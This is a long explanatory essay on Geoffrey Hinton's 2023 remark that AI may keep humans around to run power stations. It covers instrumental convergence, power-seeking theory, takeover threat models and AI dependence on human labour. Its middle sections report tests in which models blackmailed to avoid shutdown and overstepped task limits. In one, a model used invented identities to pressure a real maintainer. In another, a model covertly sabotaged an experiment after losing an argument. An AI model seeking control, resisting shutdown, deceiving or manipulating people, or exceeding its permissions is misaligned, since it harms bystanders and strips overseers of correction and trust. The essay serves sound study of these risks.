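# Geoffrey Hinton's remark that AI "may keep us around for a while to keep the power stations running"

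## What Hinton said, what he was asked, and how it was reported

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist, born in London in 1947, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. In the 1980s Hinton and his colleagues used a procedure called backpropagation to train a tiny language model, and showed that the network developed useful internal representations. Developers use the same procedure to train the large language models behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

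In the spring of 2023, at 75, Hinton left Google and began warning publicly that AI might take over from people. On 3 May, two days after the news broke, an interviewer at a conference asked him for the worst case he could imagine. Hinton replied that humanity might be a passing phase. Digital intelligence "may keep us around for a while to keep the power stations running," he said, "but after that, maybe not."

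Hinton uses "digital intelligence" to mean AI whose learned content consists of numbers, which people or machines can copy exactly and run on any suitable hardware. His nineteen-word remark contains an argument about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. He assumes that such a system could gain power over people, that it would still need their labour for a time, and that this need might be their only protection. That afternoon, he defended only the first of these assumptions at any length.

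### The talk

The New York Times broke the news of Hinton's departure from Google on Monday 1 May 2023. In *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, Metz described him as a pioneer joining the critics who think AI companies are racing toward danger. On Tuesday, Hinton told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, as far as he could tell, but soon might be (Fortune, 2023). He declined further comment that day and said he would say more at a conference on Wednesday, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*.

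The conference was EmTech Digital, MIT Technology Review's AI event, held that year at the MIT Media Lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Will Douglas Heaven, the magazine's senior editor for AI, interviewed Hinton from the stage. Hinton answered by video from home, on a borrowed or spare computer because his own had crashed shortly before. The magazine released the conversation as a podcast episode on 6 May and advertised it in a press release on 8 May.

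Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future* is a full machine transcript of the talk. It has no speaker labels and at one point renders ChatGPT as "Chachi Beauty". Its poor quality hardly matters for the sentence about power stations, because the same words appear in a press release from MIT Technology Review (2023), in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, an article for MIT's Sloan School of Management, and in a report by Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press, which Courthouse News ran as *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*. The versions differ only in whether a comma or a full stop comes before "but".

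### Why power stations came to mind

Before offering any scenario, Hinton explained how his view of computer models had changed. He had long assumed that they were worse than the brain and that improving them was a way to learn about it. In the months before the talk, he came to think that they worked differently from the brain and, in some respects, better. He estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had about a trillion connections, compared with a hundred trillion in a human brain, yet he thought it probably knew a thousand times as much as any one person. He suspected that backpropagation was a better learning algorithm than whatever the brain uses.

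He then told Heaven that digital computers use a lot of energy and need very careful fabrication, but that this makes them exact enough for many copies of a model to behave identically on different machines. If there are 10,000 copies, each processes a different share of the data and computes how its weights (the numbers that set the strengths of its connections) should change. The copies exchange these proposed changes and all apply the average, so each benefits from what the others learned. Because they are still identical, they can then repeat the process. People can't share knowledge this way. Someone who has learned quantum mechanics can't copy the weights into another person's brain, because that brain is wired differently, and so has to teach the subject slowly, in words.

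The same exactness allows a model to outlast its machine, because its stored weights can be run on another computer that executes the same instructions. Later that year, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk, Hinton (2023) presented this as a trade-off in which digital computing requires high energy use and precise fabrication but makes a model "immortal". The abstract also describes an alternative. Engineers could give up the separation of software from hardware and imitate biology, using very low-power analog computing that exploits the quirks of one particular device. By the same reasoning, a model that depended on those quirks could not simply be moved to a new machine when the old one failed.

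Hinton also discussed energy in his other interviews that week. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, he compared the new systems with the brain and conceded that the machines still used "hugely more power". Electricity was therefore a natural example of what a digital intelligence might still need from people, since the immortality he had been describing depended on it and in 2023 people supplied it.

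### The exchange

Heaven objected that there seemed to be a missing step, in which these smart machines somehow acquired motivations of their own. Hinton thought this was a very good point, and answered that a system able to set its own sub-goals (things it pursues because they help to achieve something else) would soon settle on getting more control. If such systems got carried away with that, he added, "we're in trouble". Heaven then asked what worst case Hinton thought was conceivable.

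Hinton said it was "quite conceivable that humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". He argued that digital intelligence could not have evolved directly, because it takes too much energy and too much careful fabrication, so biological intelligence had to evolve first to build it. Digital intelligence could then absorb everything people had ever written, which Hinton said was how ChatGPT had been learning and which he considered fairly slow. After that, it could start to get direct experience of the world and learn much faster. He then made the remark about the power stations.

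In Hinton's answer, people are useful to digital intelligence first because they build it, then because their writing teaches it, and finally because they keep its electricity on. He describes each of these uses as running out or mattering less over time, and in that sense humanity is a phase. He had named two physical requirements, energy and fabrication, but at the end he returned only to energy and did not mention the people who make the chips.

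He went straight on to joke that the good news was that we had worked out how to build immortal beings, but that the immortality was "not for us". He said that Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, was very interested in living forever, but that he himself thought immortality a very bad idea for old white men. Heaven suggested that Hinton might be immortal in a way, having invented so much of the technology, and talked of running into the street to unplug computers. Someone, apparently Hinton, replied that he was afraid they couldn't do that, which drew a comparison with HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses an astronaut's order.

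The bleakest line of the talk came just before a laugh, which people who have only read it in print will have missed. Hinton still seems to have meant it. About a minute later, he told Heaven that he now thought the existential risk was serious and fairly close, and that it might be quite sensible to stop developing the technology, though he thought it naive to expect anyone to do so.

### How much the sentence claims

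In "it may keep us around", "it" refers to digital intelligence, the subject of the sentences just before. Hinton did not say "superintelligence", the usual word for an AI system much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, and the adjective "superintelligent" that sometimes accompanies the quotation is a later addition. The addition is reasonable, since he had discussed systems much smarter than people earlier in the talk, but it suggests a separate kind of future machine, a distinction Hinton did not make. He spoke of the same digital intelligence throughout, which had been learning from text in the form of ChatGPT and would go on to learn from the world.

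Read strictly, Hinton's "may" leaves open whether digital intelligence would keep people around even while the power stations needed them, but his "maybe not" also allows that people might stay on after all. He didn't say how long "a while" would be. The word "conceivable" came from Heaven's question, and Hinton repeated it in his reply. Heaven had asked for an outcome that Hinton could imagine, and Hinton described one without a date or a probability. He gave his numerical estimates on other occasions.

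He did not explain how people would disappear, either. An AI that stopped keeping people around might kill them, neglect them, or leave them to dwindle in a world no longer run for their benefit. Hinton was blunter on Canadian radio the same day, though no more specific. In *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"*, Goodyear quotes him as calling it "conceivable" that advanced intelligence could take over, and adding, "It would mean the end of people."

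Hinton was already thinking along these lines before Heaven questioned him. The Spectator Australia's *‘We may be history’* (2023) takes its headline from an interview that began ten minutes after the New York Times broke the news on 1 May. In that interview, Hinton wondered aloud whether digital intelligence would replace biological intelligence as a new stage of evolution. At EmTech two days later, he added the idea of a period in which machines had the upper hand but still depended on people.

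Hinton assumes, without hedging, that digital intelligence would decide whether to keep people around and that people would have no say. That would require people to have already lost control, meaning that they could no longer correct, restrain or shut down the AI systems that affect them. Someone who thinks people would still be in control would dispute this assumption rather than Hinton's hedges.

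### The coverage

The Associated Press spread the remark most widely, but it seems to have added it after its first version of the story. Fortune published a version of the agency's report, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), at four o'clock on the afternoon of the talk, and it does not include the remark. The versions in Courthouse News and IBJ (*Scientists warn of AI dangers but don’t agree on solutions*) do. The most likely explanation is that Fortune had an earlier draft.

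In the longer version, the line comes right after the statement that humanity's survival is threatened when "smart things can outsmart us". Hinton had said those words in reply to a different question, about whether engineers could build in guard rails. He compared the attempt to a two-year-old making rules for his father. Because the longer version puts the two remarks together and omits Heaven's question, the worst case reads as a forecast, and the noun that "it" referred to is missing.

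O'Brien also quoted critics of this kind of talk. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, objected that Hinton was skipping over harms to marginalised people to worry about "something farther off". Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, an AI company in which Hinton had invested, complained of fearmongering that relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination". As quoted, neither was responding to the line about power stations. Gomez's example was a model that gets access to nuclear weapons and causes an extinction, which Hinton had not suggested in the talk. Mitchell's objection was about what deserves attention now, and it would hold even if Hinton's scenario were sound.

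MIT Technology Review's own publicity left out the fact that its interviewer, Heaven, had asked for a worst case. The magazine promoted the podcast with the "passing phase" and power stations remarks, and promised that Hinton would explain why he made them and why he was still not selling his AI investments. Its press release also replaced "it" with "advanced AI", which fixed the grammar.

Brown did better by introducing the passage with "At worst", which preserves the substance of Heaven's question. She kept the passing phase, the power stations and the immortality joke in order, but she left out the point about energy and fabrication, so her article mentions the power stations without giving the reason for them. Computerworld went further than any of these by writing in a summary line that "humans won't be needed", which turns Hinton's "maybe not" into a plain prediction.

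Much of the coverage omitted the remark. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, an Associated Press explainer of 4 May, drew on a profile of Hinton that MIT Technology Review published before the talk. The explainer mostly describes dangers from what people might do with AI, such as swaying elections or building robot soldiers. Fortune (2023), in a piece of 8 May, instead used Hinton's remark that AI systems will have learned how to manipulate people from everything Machiavelli wrote.

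Some retellings dropped Hinton's hedges entirely. *Canadian artificial intelligence leader Geoffrey Hinton piles on fears of computer takeover*, a newspaper-style column, reports that Hinton told the audience AI will soon supplant humans. It supports this with a real quotation, "I think it's serious and fairly close," but in the talk "it" referred to the existential risk. A risk can be close without the event being certain, or even likely. In the description on Upcarta's *Possible End of Humanity from AI?* (2023), a listing for a video copy of the talk, Hinton "essentially tells the audience that the end of humanity is close".

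Earlier that same week, the press had dropped a qualification from another of Hinton's remarks. He complained to Will Douglas Heaven that Cade Metz of the New York Times had tried very hard to get him to say he had regrets. He eventually said he had "maybe slight regrets", and the press reported that he had regrets. Fortune (2023) reported on 1 May that Hinton "regrets the work he has devoted his life to". Hinton told the EmTech audience that he did not really have any regrets about what he did.

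The power-stations line seems to have been quoted little after May 2023, and later books, speeches, campaigns and research papers that quote it are hard to find. Even some writers who liked the passage left the line out. Robert Wright, in Nonzero's *The Hidden Source of AI's Emerging Power*, went directly from the "passing phase" to the immortal beings. Hinton was still voicing the underlying worry in September 2026, when *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reported his view that AI systems may derive sub-goals that lead them to want to be rid of people.

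## Why Hinton expects such a system to seek control

Hinton never laid out in order the argument behind his remark about the power stations. It has four premises:

1. A capable enough digital intelligence will seek control over people.
2. For a while, it will still need their labour.
3. That need will end.
4. After that, nothing in the system's goals will protect people.

At EmTech, Hinton expected the machines to seek control. He had to explain why, because Heaven had just objected that they seem to lack motives of their own. People could also lose control without any machine seeking it, for instance by handing over one decision after another for convenience, but Hinton did not make that argument there.

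### Goals that nobody built in

Hinton conceded much of Heaven's objection. He said that people evolved, and so have goals that they find very hard to turn off. They try to avoid damaging their bodies and to get enough to eat, and they make copies of themselves, whether or not they intend to. Digital intelligences, he said, did not evolve and have no such built-in goals. He said that if people can put the goals in, "maybe it'll all be okay".

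Hinton worried that someone would sooner or later give these systems the ability to create sub-goals. Such a system could adopt control as a sub-goal even if it did not seek power at the start, because control is useful for nearly any task. Hinton repeated the point in a New Yorker profile, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), calling control "a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals". He added that nobody knew how to prevent AI systems from ever wanting to take control.

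At EmTech, Hinton said that machines "almost have" the ability to create sub-goals already, and he gave the example of versions of ChatGPT that call ChatGPT, according to Coconote's transcript. Brown reported instead that some versions of the technology, "like ChatGPT", could already create sub-goals. This omits both the "almost" and the detail that the program calls ChatGPT repeatedly, which matters because the ChatGPT of early 2023 answered a prompt and then stopped. Hinton was probably thinking of programs such as AutoGPT, which had caught programmers' attention that spring. They gave the model a large aim, had it break the aim into smaller tasks, and called it again to work on each one. The ability that worried Hinton is now an ordinary feature of the agents AI companies sell, which plan and carry out long tasks in much the same way.

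### Instrumental convergence

The idea was about fifteen years old when Hinton used it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play chess. Without special precautions, he argued, it would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, because these would help it play more and better chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His thesis, instrumental convergence, is that the same sub-goals are useful for very different final goals. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's thinking, better technology and more resources.

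Control over people is not on Bostrom's list. It follows only when people stand in the system's way, for example because they can switch it off or want the same resources for something else. Hinton made this further inference without comment. The inference is plausible for a system that people supervise, but it depends on the system's situation as well as its goal.

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, gave a mathematical proof for a simplified world of states, actions and rewards, where Omohundro and Bostrom had argued in words. To illustrate, suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to three rooms, any one of which the agent may then enter, and the right door leads to one. Each room's value is drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Every room is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that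 always reaches the best room goes left three times in four. With 99 rooms on the left and one on the right, it goes left 99 times in 100.

If the single room represents being switched off, the agent usually prefers to stay on because that leaves it more places to go. This happens even though nobody gave it a wish to survive and staying on has no value in itself.

Counting can replace the randomness. Of the 24 ways to assign four different values to the four rooms, six put the highest value in the room on the right and eighteen put it in a room on the left. This kind of counting let Turner extend the result beyond perfect optimisers. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers any procedure that chooses according to the expected utility of outcomes, and a wide range of others that someone can redirect to a different outcome by changing a setting.

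Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power at a given point, roughly, by how well it could do from there on average across many possible goals. The theorem is not true simply by this definition. In an appendix, they construct a case in which one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3, yet the move towards more power is less likely to be the best one.

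The bigger difficulty is applying the theorem to real machines, because neither developers nor training picks goals at random. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), rightly states that the prediction holds insofar as trained systems optimise the reward function used to train them. Whether language models do anything like this is an open question. An agent can also keep its options open without taking anything from anyone, as in the doors example, which involves no people.

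J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher, made a related criticism in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He also supposed that an agent's desires were random, and found that rationality would then be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or offer more choices later. He found no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including self-preservation and resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Christian Tarsney defended a more limited version of the thesis in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He agreed that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants, but argued that the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since such power is useful for almost any goal. Hinton was talking about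 machines much smarter than people, which fit Tarsney's exception better than the chatbots of 2023 do.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, Hinton's fellow Turing Award winner, thinks this worry confuses intelligence with the urge to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the urge evolved in social animals as they competed for rank and survival. They saw no reason to expect machines, which have no such history, to want to be in charge.

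Hinton had said much the same about evolution, but his argument does not depend on the urge. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to LeCun in an online debate that year by describing a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch it off on the way, and the robot can disable that person first, disabling the person is part of the best plan for getting the coffee, even though the robot has no survival instinct and no feelings about the person.

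LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to protect itself once the coffee has arrived, and that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an objective without built-in safeguards. This is a better objection than the one about evolution. It turns the disagreement into the practical question of whether the limits that developers train into a system hold when breaking them would help it finish its task. In 2023 there was little evidence either way.

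### What models have done in tests

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers in simulated jobs at fictional companies. In some scenarios the model learned that it was about to be shut down, and in others its assigned goal conflicted with the company's aims. Fortune (2025) reported that models sometimes tried blackmail, in up to 96% of runs for the worst performers, and tried to steal corporate secrets. The models would normally refuse harmful requests, and Anthropic stressed that it had deliberately limited their choices. The rates therefore don't measure how often models would seek leverage when they had other options.

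Blackmail to avoid a shutdown looks like the behaviour of Omohundro's chess robot, but Anthropic has since proposed another cause. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. If so, the models picked up a role from stories rather than working out for themselves that staying in operation was useful. The two explanations are hard to separate because many of the stories contain that reasoning. Either way, training changed the result. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) treats the blackmail as a past problem of the Claude 4 generation, and heise reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the evaluation.

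In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, found that AI agents in a cybersecurity exercise had acted against real people or organisations unconnected to it. The institute had not set out to provoke this behaviour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse off. Agents took 19 such actions across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives. In the worst case, the model tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and the institute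 found no resulting harm.

UK AISI concluded that the agent used deception to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A faulty prompt had led agents in some runs to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. No agent tried to break out of the test environment into the institute's other systems, but one left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts that it had left behind.

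*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then examined why the model had carried on. During the incident, Mythos 5 had described its target as a simulated character. The researchers recreated the situation in a simulator with no internet connection and added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers instead let it continue its task, it carried on with the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

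The researchers were rightly concerned about those three runs, but the fall from 25 to 3 also means a direct prohibition usually worked. That fits a model that puts its task ahead of other people's interests better than it fits one that wants power for itself. Järviniemi and colleagues also thought the motive was probably task completion, though they called this difficult to analyse.

They also gave eight models 100 simulated challenges to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four were at 1% or below. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the models, partly because GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it may have thought nothing was at stake. Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but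 they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, which is whether a model acts as its makers intend, so their good conduct may not carry over to situations they take to be real.

The clearest example of a sub-goal comes from a separate incident, one of four Anthropic examined in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for something that would let it open an account it needed for its task. Resources are on Bostrom's list, and the model sought them for the kind of reason he gave. When it failed to get the money, it found a free alternative and continued the exercise. Anthropic judged that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue, but it found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task.

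Models sometimes act against their instructions for reasons of their own. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) put Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional AI laboratory where it had objected to an experiment on another model and lost the argument. It interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs. The researchers had searched for failures and refined the scenario partly on Gemini, which suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looked for research sabotage by four leading models, in scenarios that varied the threat of replacement, and confirmed none.

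Current models can arrive at harmful sub-goals that nobody gave them, and their training does not reliably stop them from acting on these. A lasting drive for control would go further, leading a system to gather power across unrelated tasks, keep it after each task was done, and protect it from correction. Tests built around a single task are badly suited to detecting such a drive because they end when the task does.

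Hinton's argument may not require a lasting drive, however. As LeCun pointed out, Russell's coffee robot no longer has a reason to protect itself once the coffee has arrived. But an agent told to run a company or keep an electricity grid stable never finishes its task, so control stays useful to it for as long as it has the job.

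## How long AI would need people to keep the power on

An AI system that sought control would still depend on human labour to power, cool and repair its hardware and to make spare parts. Hinton didn't explain how this dependence would end, and published estimates of how long that would take range from a few years to half a century.

Self-sufficient AI could maintain and replace its own hardware and energy supply without people, using machines it directs. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, proposed a demanding version of the idea as a target for forecasters in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. In her version, an AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. This is stricter than Hinton's remark requires, since a system could survive without multiplying.

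Cotra's test depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If people were still building and maintaining power stations themselves, even very capable AI might fail it, because the robots needed to take over the work wouldn't exist yet. She allows that such AI might find a creative way around this.

### From one day to indefinitely

Running a power station for a day takes fuel and a few people to respond to alarms. Keeping a grid going for years also takes crews to overhaul turbines and replace transformers, and factories to make the parts. To keep running indefinitely, AI would have to replace everything that wears out, including its chips, which requires mines, chemical plants and some of the most complicated factories in the world.

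A data centre that draws one gigawatt would use roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. An American nuclear plant typically employs 500 to 800 people, who refuel each reactor every 18 to 24 months. Without people, the fuel would last more than a year in the best case, but the reactor would probably stop much sooner. Its safety systems shut it down automatically when they detect certain faults, and people then have to find the cause and restart it.

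A gas-fired station of the same size needs only a few dozen staff, but it burns roughly four million cubic metres of gas a day. The gas usually comes by pipeline, with little or none stored on site, so the station could stop within hours if the pipeline lost pressure. It therefore also depends on the people who run the gas fields and compressors. The turbines also need a serious inspection after about one to three years of continuous running.

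Solar power with batteries needs no fuel deliveries and would probably last longest without people. Panels in a sunny place average about a quarter of their rated output over a year, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need at least four gigawatts of panels. To get through sixteen hours of darkness or weak sun, it would also need about sixteen gigawatt-hours of batteries, before any allowance for losses, winter or a cloudy week. Panels last for decades, but the inverters that convert their current often need replacing after ten or fifteen years, and some fail earlier. With nobody there, output would probably decline over months or years rather than stop at once, though the data centre's pumps and computers would be breaking down too.

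These are round numbers for ordinary operation with people in the stations, so they can't show how long a station would run after everyone had left. The run times suggested here are inferred from how the equipment works. Reliable figures for unattended operation are the main thing missing from the comparison.

Chips are harder to replace than electricity. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, debated the whole supply chain in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* for Asterisk magazine. Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is tacit, held by thousands of people in Taiwan who know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them.

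Cotra replied that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work much of it out by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Both points are reasonable, but the second assumes that the existing chips and power supply would last while the system was learning.

Cotra guessed that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map the entire chain, including power production, and record which jobs people do, which jobs robots do, and how many people could vanish without affecting the AI. The figure depends on where one stops counting, since power station technicians rely on farmers and other workers.

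### What dependence means for a takeover

Writers on loss of control treat this dependence both as an obstacle for an AI system and as a reason for it to act. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, explains the reason to act in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The paper considers a system with a strong goal of preserving itself, which must therefore avoid being switched off. As long as it needs people, they can switch it off or withdraw their work, so it may be rational for the system to end its dependence first and then make sure that people can't disable it. In the extreme case, eliminating people would remove the threat permanently.

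On this account, an AI that needs people has a motive to stop needing them, so we can't rely on the dependence to last just because it is useful to us. Bengio and colleagues also think an AI could gain power before robots could replace human workers. It could covertly influence political leaders and public opinion, pay individuals or companies to do things for it, or hack critical infrastructure. They think a deal between people and a self-preserving AI might hold during this period, but expect it to last only until the AI could take over.

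The argument depends on the goal it starts from. The tests of current models gave better evidence that models will overstep limits to finish a task than that they have any lasting wish to survive. A system without such a wish would have less reason to build its own power stations, though it might still do so if someone gave it a task that required them.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the philanthropic foundation Open Philanthropy, treats physical work mainly as an obstacle for an AI seeking power. He distinguishes seeking power from getting it, and lists factors that would affect whether an attempt succeeded. One is how much infrastructure is automated. A misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended, could control automated factories and electrical grids more easily than ones that need human workers.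 Another is how easily the system could obtain human labour where automation fell short, whether by payment, promises, persuasion or coercion.

Robots and human recruits can substitute for each other. A system that can recruit people easily can manage with few robots, so a shortage of robots doesn't settle the question. Carlsmith also pointed out that much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by the time anyone builds systems capable of such an attempt, so today's power stations may be a poor guide to the ones those systems would rely on.

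### Whether being needed protects anyone

The length of the supply chain is the best reason to think that AI's dependence on people protects them. Lee gave the example of a mine in Chile. If AI needs a resource from that mine, and the machines there can do 99% of the work, someone still has to be in Chile to do the rest. Similar jobs are scattered across the world, in forests, in crawl spaces and up telephone poles, so keeping technicians captive in one place wouldn't be enough. An AI system that killed everyone before it had replaced these workers would also destroy itself.

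Hinton's own remarks about plumbing, which power stations also need, give some support to this view. He once advised the journalist Nicholas Thompson's teenage son to become a plumber. When Thompson reminded him of this in an interview on 31 May 2024, Hinton said that he had been somewhat humorous but did think plumbing would outlast most professions. According to Digital Watch's transcript, *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he also called physical manipulation the thing AI was "worst at", but added that it was getting better quickly.

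But a system that can't turn a valve may be able to get a person to turn it. Hinton made this point at EmTech, several minutes before his remark about the power stations. According to Coconote, he warned that AI much smarter than people would be very good at manipulating them. He compared people in that position to a two-year-old who is asked to choose between peas and cauliflower and doesn't realise that he needn't have either. Even if such systems couldn't pull levers directly, he said, they could "certainly get us to pull" them. He added that someone who can manipulate people can invade a building in Washington without going there, an apparent reference to the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

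The manipulation need not be very clever. Most power station workers already work for wages, on instructions from managers they may seldom meet, and they would have no obvious reason to stop if an AI system gave the instructions through a company. To protect themselves by refusing to work, they would have to know whom they were working for, agree that it was dangerous, and stop together. That would be hard, particularly since switching off the electricity would hurt their own families first.

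Attempts at persuasion can also fail. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured during the UK AI Security Institute's exercise rejected its code. However, one careful person's refusal doesn't show how thousands of workers would respond to a much more capable system.

Dependence also protects fewer people than it may seem to. Bengio and colleagues observe that a predator can't hunt its prey to extinction if it needs the prey to survive. It can still kill many individual animals, though. If AI needed fifty million workers, they would make up less than one per cent of humanity. Even counting the farmers and doctors who support them, there might be billions of people whose work AI didn't need.

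The workers an AI did need would not have to be in charge of anything, either. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a version of Hinton's scenario and thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Dependence is therefore a fairly good argument against sudden and total extinction, at least if the AI understands its own situation and wants to continue. It is a much weaker argument against loss of control, which Hinton assumes in his remark.

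The protection would also weaken before AI stopped needing people. Cotra told Lee that it matters a great deal whether AI needs a million people or a thousand, because once the number is in the hundreds or low thousands, coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. Lee doubted that the number would fall that low while robots still lacked important abilities. He thought AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, but that this would take tens of millions of people, who he hoped wouldn't put up with it.

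### How long "a while" might be

Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI could do without people. In January 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. In their later debate, Lee put the chance of it happening within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

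Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate the physical and digital parts of AI production in parallel, and that AI will become much more intelligent. She suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies. If so, better AI would make existing robots far more useful. She also thinks that very advanced AI might skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines, which makes it harder to predict confidently that AI will need people for a long time.

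Lee also thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heal its cuts. A robot that costs a million dollars, runs for two hours on a charge and goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor can't replace a maintenance worker, however intelligent its software. He also saw a company's delivery robots work well on a university campus, but six years later they still weren't everywhere, and he couldn't say exactly why.

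Production figures are a reason for caution about how far robots could replace people in the short run. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that robot output doubles about every three years, on average across all types. The main limit on humanoid production is the supply of high-precision reducers, sets of gears that slow a motor down and increase its turning force. Current supply is enough for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year, about thirty times present output, and Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand. None of these forecasts includes evidence on how many of the robots could do a shift in a power station, which would be more useful here than any production total.

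Growth could be much faster once robots can build robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), describe a first stage in which AI directs human workers through phones and sensors. They estimate that better-run firms, more productive workers and moving office workers into manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold. In the next stage, robots replace the workers, and the number of robots at first doubles in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

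They reached the one-year figure in two ways. In 2022, American manufacturers added value worth about half of their physical capital, which suggests that such capital could reproduce itself in roughly two years, or less if AI managed it better. They also calculated that a humanoid robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of work a year could pay for its own construction in five months, which they lengthened to about a year because new factories cost money and take time to build. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses American government tables of what each industry buys from the others and arrives at a similar rate, with physical output doubling roughly every year.

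Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note. Its large central assumption is that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, and the one-year doubling begins only then. Hinton considered this AI's weakest ability, so the estimate can't be used to predict when the doubling would begin.

The disagreement with Lee seems to be mostly about how long a good robot prototype will take. Suppose there were 100,000 robots good enough to replace human workers, and AI needed 100 million. That is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling a year. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it doubled after every three, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and all ten a little over five years. Lee allows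 ten to twenty years to go from a good prototype to 100 million robots or more. Even twenty years is less than half of his fifty-year median, so most of that median must come from waiting for the prototype.

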